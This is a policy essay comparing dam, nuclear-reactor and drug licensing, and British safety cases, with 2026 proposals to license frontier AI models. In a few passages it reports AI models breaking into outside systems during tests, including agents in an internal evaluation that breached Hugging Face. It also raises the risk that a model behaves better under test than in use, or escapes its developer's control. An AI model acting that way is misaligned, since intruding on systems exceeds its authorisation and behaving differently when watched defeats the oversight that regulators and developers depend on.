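In 2023 Congress gave agencies one year to finish an environmental assessment and two years for an impact statement. The time limit starts when the agency decides that a study is necessary, declares an application complete or issues a notice of intent, whichever comes first. The agency controls all three, so it can delay the start. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), an agency could also extend the deadline by as much time as it needed to finish.

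It will take several more years of data to tell whether the deadlines work. The median for 2024 statements was 2.2 years, so more than half took longer than two years, but all of those began before the law passed in June 2023. Any review that began after the law passed and finished by the end of 2024 took less than 19 months, so it necessarily met the deadline.

Faster reviews may also lead to more lawsuits, which can delay a project by more than the time saved. The R Street Institute (2021) reports that agencies with short reviews, such as the Forest Service, were 1.4 times as likely as other agencies to face litigation, and that longer preparation was associated with more victories in court. But the Forest Service also makes decisions about logging, which would attract lawsuits no matter how long it spent on them.

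### The permitting law of 2026

The Supreme Court's *Seven County* decision and the withdrawal of the council's regulations had already loosened the procedure in 2025. That December the House passed the SPEED Act, which would have further limited reviews and lawsuits, by 221 votes to 196. The Senate negotiated its own bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, and passed it by 62 to 33 on 19 November 2026 (Holland & Knight's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Package; House Action Is Next* (2026)). The House approved it on 1 December by 249 to 176 (Down To Earth's *US House passes bill to fast-track energy projects, limit environmental scrutiny* (2026)). President Trump signed it two days later, and CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill* calls it the biggest overhaul of permitting in decades.

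Legal 500's *Senate Advances Bipartisan Permitting Reform Legislation* (2026) sets out the bill's main provisions as they stood in November. The bill kept the one-year and two-year deadlines and added new ones for the permits that follow a study: 90 days for federal agencies taking part in the review and 120 for others. Opponents would have 150 days to sue and would generally need to have raised the issue during public comment. A judge who found a study inadequate would usually have to send it back to the agency and leave the approval in force. According to Sheppard's *BAAJA Permitting Reform* (2026), agencies could also limit the alternatives they consider to doing nothing and options that meet the developer's own goals.

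The 90-day and 120-day limits at least address the right stage, since relicensing a dam took more than two years after the environmental study was complete. But they may not be met either, because state certification under the Clean Water Act took nearly three years despite a one-year limit. Legal Planet's *What BAAJA Would Do to Clean Water Act Section 401* (2026) objects that the bill needlessly reduces the states' certification power, which protects streams and rivers. If certification gets faster because states can ask for less, those waters will be less protected.

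The act's effects will take a while to appear. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026), the bill as introduced gave agencies 180 days to rewrite their procedures. That period would run to the start of June 2027. The Center for Progressive Reform argues that environmental review is rarely the primary cause of delay over the whole life of a project.

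### Building the dam, and what reviews missed

Construction causes long delays of its own. *Should We Build More Large Dams?* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2014) covers 245 large dams built in 65 countries between 1934 and 2007. On average, the dams took 8.6 years to build, 44% longer than planned, and cost 96% more than budgeted, not counting inflation. The median cost overrun was 27%, so a minority of projects with very large overruns accounts for much of the average.

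Dam-industry bodies objected that the sample was unrepresentative. The world has more than 45,000 large dams, and the study could include only those with usable surviving records of budget and schedule. Many of the dams in the sample are also decades old, and builders may have improved since. These are good reasons not to apply the 96% figure to the next dam, but weaker reasons to doubt that overruns are common, since about three-quarters of the sample went over budget.

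The 8.6 years of building and the five years of American licensing aren't directly comparable, because they come from very different projects. The median original licence in the American sample was for a small plant of 4.9 megawatts. The overruns do show that a review can be very valuable if it stops a bad project. Ansar and his colleagues concluded that in most countries large hydropower dams cost too much and take too long to pay off.

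Reviews often failed to stop bad projects. The World Commission on Dams, whose members included both dam builders and their opponents, estimated in 2000 that large dams had displaced 40 to 80 million people. Many of those dams had no environmental assessment. The commission found that assessments, where they existed, often came too late to affect the choice of project and were limited to ways of reducing the damage.

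Thailand's Pak Mun dam, one of the commission's case studies, had World Bank money and an environmental study, but the study dated from 1982 and covered an earlier design at a different spot on the river. Planners expected the dam to displace 241 households, but it displaced about 1,700. Fish catches directly upstream fell by 60 to 80%, and the fish ladder did not work well.

### Two arguments for AI

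This record can support opposite conclusions about AI. Advocates of caution can argue that a society that studies a dam for years should not release more dangerous systems after a few weeks. Critics of red tape can respond that dam reviews show how procedure grows until its burdens outweigh its benefits, and that AI regulation should avoid the same problem.

The caution argument is based on a sensible principle, that people should check something more carefully the more harm it could do. But the number of years a check takes is a poor measure of how careful it is. FERC's own study of a dam takes about a year, and the fieldwork before it takes years, partly because fish migrate once a year. AI testing can go faster because testers can run thousands of copies of a model at the same time. Some harms from AI take time to appear, such as people becoming dependent on a chatbot, but delaying release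 would not reveal them because nobody would be using the model.

The argument for a long review is strongest where releasing a model is irreversible. Nobody can recall published weights, so publishing them justifies a much longer review than offering access to the same model. It arguably also justifies a more demanding review than building a dam, because a dam can be removed. Four dams on the Klamath River had been removed by 2024, though only after about two decades of conflict and negotiation.

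Dams last a long time, which is another reason to take time over approving them. A bad licence condition can last for 30 to 50 years, so it makes sense to spend a few years debating it. Companies replace frontier models far more often, which gives a regulator frequent chances to correct its mistakes. If reviewing a model took as long as relicensing a dam, regulators would still be studying the model long after its developer had stopped selling it.

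The red-tape argument is also incomplete. Showing that procedure has outgrown its benefit requires measuring the benefit, and figures on duration measure only part of the burden. The median time for an impact statement fell by 28% between 2020 and 2024, before the latest reforms, so procedure does not only grow. The dam record supports the narrower complaint that delays build up when many agencies can each add conditions or withhold approval, and that this burdens small projects disproportionately. A single AI regulator with one timetable would avoid much of this, but the problem would probably return if federal, state and sectoral regulators each had to approve a model.

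Dams also differ from AI in whom they harm. The people whose homes a reservoir will flood live in a known valley, so they can attend hearings, hire lawyers and negotiate. That takes years, but it produces the settlements that are among the best results of relicensing. The future victims of a fraud or cyberattack carried out with an AI model don't know they will be victims, so years of consultation would not give them the same protection. Data centres are more like dams, because their neighbours can object to the noise, water use and power lines.

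Competition supports those who see long approvals as red tape, though less than it first appears. China can't build a dam in Oregon if the United States delays one, but if the United States delays an AI model, a foreign company may release a similar one first. The delay would then prevent little of the harm that either model would do. But a rule that applies to every company selling in the United States gives none of them an advantage over the others there, and an unsafe model is still unsafe if a rival has already released one.

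A delay of the same length would also cost an AI company a larger share of its income than it costs a dam's owner. A dam that opens five years late still runs for its full life. If its owner discounts future income at 5% a year, the delay cuts the value of that income by about 22%, since 1/1.05^5 is 0.78. An AI model released late loses part of its life, because its successor still arrives on schedule. If a company expects to sell a model for one year at a steady rate, a review that delays the release by about eleven weeks costs it the same 22%. If a rival is only a month behind, the company could lose considerably more.

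## Licensing: forbidden until permitted

A licensing agency can refuse a project, while an agency that only studies it cannot. The licensing agency can also stop the project by doing nothing, so the applicant has to produce the evidence and bear the cost of waiting.

A licensing law has to specify when a licence is required, what the applicant submits, who decides, what conditions apply afterwards, and how the agency can suspend the licence. American reactor law covers all of these in detail.

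### How a reactor gets its licence

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, nobody may build or run a civilian reactor of any size without a federal licence. University research reactors need one too, though the requirements for them are lighter.

The older route has two stages. To get a construction permit, a company submits an environmental report and a preliminary safety analysis, which describes the site, the design and the accidents the plant must withstand. The NRC's staff question the company, often over several rounds, and write their own safety evaluation. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that Congress wrote into law in 1957, examines the application separately and sends the commissioners a public letter.

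A hearing follows, where neighbours or a state can contest the application if they show that the plant would affect them and raise a specific, supported objection. Even if nobody objects, the law has long required a hearing at which the staff defend their review. The commissioners then decide.

During construction, the company applies for an operating licence with a final version of the safety analysis. Owners therefore risked building a plant they could not operate. A utility finished the Shoreham plant on Long Island in 1984, at a cost of about $6 billion, but never sold power from it commercially because the county and the state refused to take part in evacuation planning. In 1989 the NRC added a combined licence, which authorises both construction and operation before building starts. The licence lists the inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass, and the owner can't load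 fuel until the NRC finds that the plant has passed them.

An operating licence lasts up to 40 years, and the owner can renew it for 20 years at a time. Its conditions specify, for example, which safety equipment must be working while the reactor runs. The NRC can suspend a licence at once if safety requires it. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

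The NRC also has a rule about changes to plants, which an AI regulator might want to copy. An owner may modify a plant without the NRC's approval unless the change would make an accident more than minimally more likely, make a new kind of accident possible, or fail one of several other tests. Changes that fail any of these tests need a licence amendment. A similar rule would let an AI developer make small updates without a fresh review each time. It would be harder to apply to AI, because engineers can usually calculate how a new pump affects the risk of an accident, whereas a developer has to test a model again to find out how further training has changed it.

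### Review times and costs

Recent reviews have taken from 18 months to four years. TerraPower asked only for permission to build and will need an operating licence later, so the three reviews below aren't equivalent.

| Applicant | Permission sought | Length of review |
|---|---|---|
| Vogtle units 3 and 4, Georgia | Combined licence | March 2008 to February 2012 |
| NuScale | Approval of a small reactor design | March 2017 to August 2020 (staff review) |
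| TerraPower, Wyoming | Construction permit | May 2024 to December 2025 (safety review) |

Preparing an application can cost far more than the review. NuScale says it spent over $500 million and two million hours of labour developing the information for its application. A company that submits too little information can lose its investment. In January 2022, after almost two years, the NRC rejected an application from Oklo, a start-up with an unusual small reactor, because the company had not supplied enough information about possible accidents.

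In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on any new reactor within 18 months. The NRC charges applicants about $300 an hour, so a slow review used to bring in more fees. The order also required the NRC to cap those fees, which leaves the agency with more of the cost if a review runs late.

In November 2026 the House passed six nuclear bills, which Keith (2026) describes in *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures*. One would drop the hearing on certain applications when no affected party asks for it. Another would change the role of the advisory committee. A third would let companies start building uranium enrichment plants at their own risk before they have a final licence, which supporters say could save more than a year. None becomes law unless the Senate agrees.

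### Whether the NRC made reactors uneconomic

AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that the NRC kept tightening its requirements, in a "regulatory ratchet", until new nuclear plants were no longer profitable to build. The essay treats this as a hopeful precedent for people who want to stop AI, because the industry stalled while the rest of society carried on. Opponents of AI licensing cite the same history as a warning.

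The essay overstates part of the story. It opens with an imagined person in 1978 being told that no new American plant would be built until 2023. According to the essay's notes, this isn't quite fair. The period runs from when work started on one plant to when another was completed, and Watts Bar 2, begun in 1973, was completed in 2016.

The timing also suggests other causes. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered from 1974 until orders stopped in 1978, and the NRC did not open until January 1975. Growth in electricity demand slowed sharply after the 1973 oil shock, and high interest rates then made any project that took a decade to build much more expensive. Defenders of the ratchet theory can reply that the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had already begun to tighten its rules.

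In a 2020 *Joule* paper, Eash-Gates and colleagues broke down reactor construction costs over five decades. "Soft" factors outside the standard reactor hardware, such as supervising labour, accounted for more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation explained only part of that increase.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed the Vogtle reactors in early 2012. The first began commercial operation in July 2023, and the cost of the pair rose from about $14 billion to more than $30 billion. Two reactors of the same design in South Carolina were also licensed, but their owners abandoned them in 2017 after spending billions. Waiting for a licence was not the main problem in either case. But a licence continues to add costs after it is granted, because the builder has to match the approved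 design and document that it has done so. Some of the supervisors on site were presumably there for that reason. Regulation probably raised the cost of American reactors substantially, but it is probably not enough to explain what happened to the industry.

An assessment of AI licensing should count the time spent preparing evidence as well as the wait for a decision. A 30-day review could be very expensive if the evidence for it took a year to assemble, and an 18-month limit on the regulator does not shorten that year.

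### Drug approval and what it depends on

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether the US Food and Drug Administration's way of approving medicines could work for frontier models. A company tests a new molecule on animals, then asks the FDA for permission to test it on people, and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. Phase I trials check for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers. Phases II and III test safety and effectiveness in patients. The trials usually take several years. The company then submits all the results in an enormous dossier, and the FDA aims to decide within about ten months of accepting it, or six for a priority drug. After approval, the FDA can order more studies, change the label or take the drug off the market.

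The mechanism combines compulsory tests with a veto. Carpenter and Ezell argue that each makes the other more effective. The regulator's standard is usually higher than the company's own, so the company tests more. It also tests in the way the regulator wants, because results from other tests won't get the drug approved. Since the newest drugs earn the most, a company has a strong reason to keep a good reputation with the regulators who will judge its next drug. This last incentive should also apply to AI developers, because their new models quickly displace old ones.

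Other conditions carry over less well. A drug stays the same molecule after approval, so the FDA can pool the experience of thousands of patients who took it. But anyone with access to an AI model's weights can retrain it, and companies build it into products that change what it can do, so an accident with one version may reveal little about another.

Drug regulators also know most of what can go wrong. They have measured liver damage for decades, for example, and can estimate its probability from large trials. Nobody has a comparable measure of the risk that a model will contribute to a catastrophe. Testers can only look for dangers they have imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests before the financial crisis of 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Unlike a molecule, a model might also behave better under test than in use.

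Licensing also depends on outside monitoring. Doctors and statisticians monitor clinical trials in hospitals, and insurers won't normally pay for an unapproved drug. Banks, the other industry that Carpenter and Ezell consider, had more than 60,000 government examiners in 2022. AI laboratories have nothing like this, though cloud companies could probably spot a very large training run. Even the FDA struggles to hold companies to their promises once it has approved a drug and given up its veto. Companies had promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed 26.

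Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out drug-style approval for AI. The FDA's powers grew in stages. In 1906 the government could only remove bad drugs already on sale. It began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962. Lighter rules for AI might produce the knowledge that a stricter regime needs. They concede the main weakness of this approach, that the worst harm might come while regulators are still learning.

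One gap has narrowed since the paper came out in 2024, because a regulator can now define and count at least one type of harmful event. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) lists cases from this year in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into outside systems during tests. Counting such cases still doesn't give the regulator a probability for the far larger disasters that most licensing proposals are meant to prevent.

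### American proposals, from weakest to strongest

The only scheme in force is voluntary. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, the US government invites developers to give it access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them (Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026)). An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, and companies had pushed for 14 (Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*). The order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing or pre-clearance (Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). OpenAI said within days that it would take part (Dent (2026), *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). Outsiders can't easily judge the scheme because the White House,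 which finalised the detailed framework in August, had not published it by 10 September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026)).

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would let the government stop a model only by going to court, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

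The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use on finding an imminent catastrophic risk, according to its sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The bill defines such a risk with similar figures for deaths and damage. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. After an order, the developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify it, and could then go to court. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

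The bill creates a licence for the outside organisations that would check the largest developers. The developers would publish a report on each new model before or at its release, but wouldn't need anyone's approval.

The bill went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it and that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes. Trahan's outline of 19 November would let states keep stricter laws, but she has not released the full text.

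The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. Companies would have to maintain the ability to shut down their systems, and they would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)). This bill too was still in committee in late November.

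In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) proposes an agency that could investigate companies, write rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders. On licensing, he writes only that the commission "might" have that authority and adds that this is not clear. The proposal is therefore not necessarily a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI, although the post begins with that agency. He calls all his notes tentative.

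Representative Ro Khanna has made a clearer proposal. On 10 September, Khanna (2026) called for a new federal agency and for certification before a model is released. Certification would cover containment, including kill switches and human permission before a system rewrites itself, and releasing a model without it would be a crime. He later announced a Human Control Over AI Act, which would also ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, as Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. On 18 November he was still only planning to introduce the bill, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

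Representative Pramila Jayapal would license the company as well as the product. Under her National AI Charter Act, AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new authority (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026)). Charters would need reapproval every ten years. Companies would also have to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before releasing them. The act is a framework and not yet a bill, and it doesn't define "AI company", so it's unclear whether a bank that trains its own fraud detector would need a charter.

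The Sanders–Casar bill is harsher still, since its pause on advanced development would last until a new agency had a process for reviewing models.

The table shows what would happen to a new model if no official did anything.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | In force, voluntary | Release goes ahead |
| Anthropic's draft | Private draft | Release goes ahead |
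| FRONTIER Act | In House committees, under revision | Release goes ahead |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In House committee | Release goes ahead |
| Sunstein's commission | Tentative proposal | Depends on whether Congress adds licensing |
| Khanna's agency | Announced, no bill yet | Release is a crime |
| Jayapal's charters | Framework, no bill yet | High-risk systems stay unreleased |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Introduced | Advanced development stays paused |

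Only the last three work like a reactor licence. The emergency powers listed above them require officials to notice a danger, gather evidence and act in time, and nobody can withdraw weights that a developer has already published. But these powers don't delay harmless models while an understaffed agency works through a queue.

None of the stronger proposals will be easy to enact. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but President Trump can veto what they pass, and he has said that the companies will police each other.

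### Binding duties without approval in Europe

The EU's AI Act imposes binding rules on AI without requiring a licence. It bans a few uses outright, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants. Once those requirements apply, providers must show that a high-risk system meets them before selling it. In most cases the provider makes that assessment itself, but in some an outside body must do it.

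Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights and report serious incidents. It can then release the model without waiting for the Commission to respond.

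The Commission can demand information, evaluate the model itself, and restrict or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A large fine, like a veto, gives a company a reason to be careful before release, but only if it expects to be caught and to be able to pay for any harm that results.

### A threshold that wears out

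A reactor needs a licence simply because it is a reactor, but most AI proposals need a numerical threshold to separate frontier models from the rest. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets it at 10^26 FLOP of training compute. The count includes any fine-tuning the developer adds later, so a company can't stay under the threshold by training in stages. It is less clear whether a small firm that fine-tunes somebody else's published model would count as having trained a frontier model.

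The main problem is that algorithms improve. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year. Two years after Congress chose the threshold, a developer could use a ninth of the compute, about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26, to match the models Congress was worried about, and none of the bill's duties would apply.

The factor of three is an estimate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. The range was wide, from about five to 14 months. After two years, matching the performance that 10^26 FLOP buys today would take about 3 × 10^25 FLOP at the slow end and 4 × 10^24 at the fast end. The threshold becomes less effective in either case.

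A fixed threshold also becomes too broad over time. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford to train a model with 10^26 FLOP, including companies whose models are well behind the frontier by then. The law would then cover models that are no longer a concern, while still missing some that are.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the official in charge would review the thresholds at least every two years, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", but could only raise them. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold, which would take another act of Congress. The bill's emergency orders would not cover models below the thresholds either, since they apply only to frontier models as the bill defines them. The European Commission can move its threshold in either direction and can also designate a model that falls below it.

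The AI Kill Switch Act sets its threshold in dollars instead. It covers systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. When an operator offers the system to others, the Act applies only if the operator also earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a little below the FRONTIER Act's line. At $1 an hour, it buys 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. A cost threshold would therefore become outdated faster than a fixed FLOP threshold, because cheaper computing raises the amount of compute it allows while the compute needed for a dangerous model falls.

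The executive order relies on a classified benchmark of what models can do in cybersecurity. The benchmark measures what officials care about and stays meaningful as algorithms improve. But developers can't test a model before it exists, and they can't plan around a secret pass mark. The benchmark would also miss a model that is harmless in cybersecurity but dangerous in biology.

A sensible law would probably use compute to decide which developers must report and submit to tests, and use the test results to decide which models need permission. The compute threshold could then be low, because crossing it would place little burden on a company. Regulators would still have to lower it every year or two, and small models trained to imitate large ones would fall below it.

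### Capture, incumbents and unreleased models

Some opponents of licensing would rather let companies release what they like and pay for any harm. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that liability works only if someone can pay afterwards, and that nobody could after a catastrophe. This is a good reason to license the few models that might cause one, but not to license a customer-service chatbot.

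Regulatory capture is a more serious worry. The NRC gets most of its budget from the companies it regulates, Jayapal's authority would depend on charter fees, and Sunstein suggests that AI companies might fund his commission. An agency would also have to hire people who understand frontier models, most of whom work for the companies that build those models. The usual safeguards are public reasons for each decision, limits on moving between agency and industry, and hearings that outsiders can join. One of the House's nuclear bills would cut back such hearings in uncontested cases.

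In the United States in 2026, capture by the president may be the more pressing danger. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk this year, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic has sued. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that even the voluntary order could allow "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. A veto over every new model would give the administration much more power over such companies. Sunstein would prefer an independent commission for this reason, but thinks the Supreme Court has probably made one unconstitutional. He suggests that the president might publicly promise not to dismiss commissioners without cause, but admits that the promise would be unenforceable.

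Anthropic's draft deals with this better than the others, because a judge has to agree before anything stops. The drawback is that the government must prove its case when it knows least about the model. A licensing law could provide some of the same protection by giving the agency a deadline and letting companies appeal refusals in court.

Licensing also favours large companies, because few start-ups could spend what NuScale spent before earning anything. The bills therefore exempt smaller developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer must publish a risk framework and undergo annual audits only once it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, so any company covered can afford an auditor. But these thresholds also exempt a small company with a dangerous model, and such companies become more likely as training gets cheaper.

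Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval may work best in an industry with few firms, because a regulator can watch them all. Jayapal wants to both break up and license the large AI companies, but breaking them up would make licensing harder.

The last objection is that a licence for release comes too late. A failed drug can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone, but somebody can steal an unreleased model, and the model can do damage while its developer is using it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were part of an internal evaluation at OpenAI and used one of the company's unreleased models. The breach prompted the AI Kill Switch Act, which was introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed what had happened. But the Act might well not have covered the breach, because it applies to systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured tests.

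Reactor law deals with this by requiring permission in stages. An AI version could require one permit before a large training run, a second before the developer uses the model widely inside the company, a third before it sells access, and a fourth before it publishes the weights. Nobody knows what a model can do before it is trained, so the first permit would have to cover the laboratory: how well the developer guards the weights, whether the test environment is cut off from the internet, and whether staff can shut a run down. Khanna's certification for containment is similar. A data centre stays in one place and changes slowly, so inspectors could check it much as they check a reactor, without holding up each new model.

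The later permits would have to be quick. If the regulator took the 18 months that the NRC now has for a reactor, and algorithms kept improving threefold each year, a competitor could match a 10^26 FLOP model with about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP by the time the regulator decided. The 30 days in the executive order would avoid this, but would leave time only to run existing tests. Much of the work would have to happen before the developer applied, as it does with a drug, and the regulator would have to decide in advance how much risk it would accept.

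## Proving that a hazardous system is safe enough

A regulator that has decided how much risk to accept still has to check that an applicant stays below that limit. Reactor engineers calculate how often a serious accident can be expected and compare the result with a numerical target. Operators of British oil platforms write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A safety case can include calculated probabilities, so many industries combine the two methods.

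### Calculating how often a reactor core will be damaged

Engineers call the calculation probabilistic risk assessment. A team led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT finished the first full version for American power reactors in 1975. An assessment starts with initiating events, which are disturbances that force a plant's safety systems to act, such as a burst pipe or a loss of power from the grid. For each event, analysts draw an event tree, a diagram that branches at every safety system according to whether the system works or fails. They multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the probabilities along each path to get the frequency of that path. They then add the frequencies of the paths that end in damage to the fuel to get the core damage frequency.

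The NRC's benchmark for this frequency is about one in 10,000 per reactor-year, meaning one reactor running for one year. The NRC uses it as a guide when it judges rules and changes to plants, not as a licence condition. A hundred reactors that only just met it would together average one such accident per century. Such an accident might not harm the public, because a containment building can hold the radioactive material in.

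Nobody could confirm such a low frequency by watching reactors run. After n reactor-years without an accident, we can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n per year, so confirming a rate of one in 10,000 per year would take 30,000 accident-free reactor-years. The world's power reactors have run for a total of about 20,000, and the three best-known accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, destroyed or badly damaged five cores. Risk assessors instead estimate the frequency from the failure rates of parts, which fail much more often. Plants regularly test their emergency generators, for example, so engineers know roughly how often one fails to start.

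Suppose a plant loses power from the grid 0.04 times a year, or once in 25 years. It has two emergency generators, and each fails 2% of the time. If both fail, the staff have a 90% chance of restoring power before the fuel overheats. The event tree then has four paths:

| Generator A | Generator B | Power restored in time | Outcome | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Not needed | Safe | 0.0392 |
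| Fails | Works | Not needed | Safe | 0.000784 |
| Fails | Fails | Yes | Safe | 0.0000144 |
| Fails | Fails | No | Core damage | 0.0000016 |

The last path is expected once in 625,000 years. But multiplying the probabilities assumes that the two generators fail independently. Suppose instead that 5% of each generator's failures have a cause that disables both, such as contaminated fuel or a mistake the same mechanic made on each. The chance that both fail rises from 0.04% to about 0.14%, which makes core damage 3.4 times as likely. A third generator would have cut the original figure by 98%, but it cuts the new one by only about a quarter if the shared cause disables all three.

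A flood can raise the risk even more. If one cuts off grid power, disables the generators and prevents repairs once every 2,000 years on average, it adds 0.0005 core-damage accidents a year, about 300 times the figure in the table and five times the NRC's benchmark. Something similar happened at Fukushima in 2011, when an earthquake cut the power lines, the tsunami that followed flooded nearly all the emergency generators, and three reactors melted down. Analysts estimate shared failures from operating records, but they can include a flood only if they have thought of it.

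### Safety cases, from chemical plants to oil platforms

A safety case has three parts. Claims state what must be true, evidence supports them, and arguments explain why the evidence is good enough. On an oil platform, one claim might be that the crew would survive a fire. The operator could divide it into smaller claims: that people can reach a refuge, that the refuge will keep out smoke for an hour, and that boats or helicopters can collect them within that hour. Drills, fire tests and rescue times would be the evidence. Readers can then challenge a particular step, which is difficult when they have only test results.

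British law also requires operators to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable. The courts explained in a 1949 case about a coal mine that this means an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a device that lasts 20 years would cut the annual chance of an accident that kills ten people from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. Over its lifetime it would save 0.18 lives on average, worth £360,000 if the state values a life at £2 million. At £500,000 the device would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the operator would probably have to buy it, because the cost is only about 1.4 times the benefit. An operator that meets a numerical target must therefore still make any cheap improvement that remains.

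*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal British use of safety cases to the nuclear industry in 1965. Accidents spread the idea to other industries. In 1974 a temporary pipe failed at a chemical plant in Flixborough, Lincolnshire, and the resulting explosion killed 28 workers. Two years later, a plant near Milan released dioxin over the town of Seveso. In 1982 the European Community adopted the Seveso Directive, which required operators of the most dangerous sites to send the authorities a safety report. Britain put it into effect in 1984, but only for sites on land.

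On 6 July 1988 the Piper Alpha platform exploded in the North Sea, and 167 people died. The day shift had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance. The night shift, unaware of this, started the pump, and the leaking gas ignited. The walls could resist fire but not a blast. The explosion wrecked the control room, and nobody could start the fire pumps, which the crew had earlier switched to manual operation to protect divers. A single explosion defeated several protections at once, like the flood in the reactor example.

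Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the inquiry, reported in 1990 and made 106 recommendations. He wanted operators to show that they had thought through their own hazards, not just follow detailed rules. The 1992 offshore regulations required each operator to write a safety case that identified everything that could cause a major accident, evaluated the risks, and showed that the operator had reduced them as low as reasonably practicable. The case also had to describe how the operator managed and audited safety. No platform could operate until the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, had accepted its case, and operators had to resubmit the case at least every three years. Existing platforms had until November 1995 to comply, more than seven years after the disaster.

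### Whether safety cases work

Britain has had no offshore disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since 1988, but this is weak evidence that safety cases work. Even if such disasters happened once every 25 years on average, there would be a 22% chance of none in 38 years. Leaks are more informative because there are more of them, and serious oil and gas leaks on British platforms became less common after the regulations. But the industry also got a new regulator and better equipment in those years, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the safety cases.

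Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, complained in 2011 that there was little evidence beyond personal opinion that safety cases work. She also thought the format encourages bias, because people whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She would rather they look for ways it could be dangerous.

The loss of a military aircraft gives her argument some support. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, probably because leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod only a few years earlier. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave reviewed it in 2009 and found that it was full of errors and that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open. He said the work had become a paperwork exercise because of a widespread assumption that the aircraft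 was "safe anyway" after flying for 30 years. The Ministry of Defence and its independent adviser, QinetiQ, had not prevented this.

Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases". He wanted them to be short and, where possible, written by the people who run the equipment. The Nimrod's safety case had all the formal parts, including an outside check, so a law that only lists the required contents of an AI safety case could easily produce a similar one.

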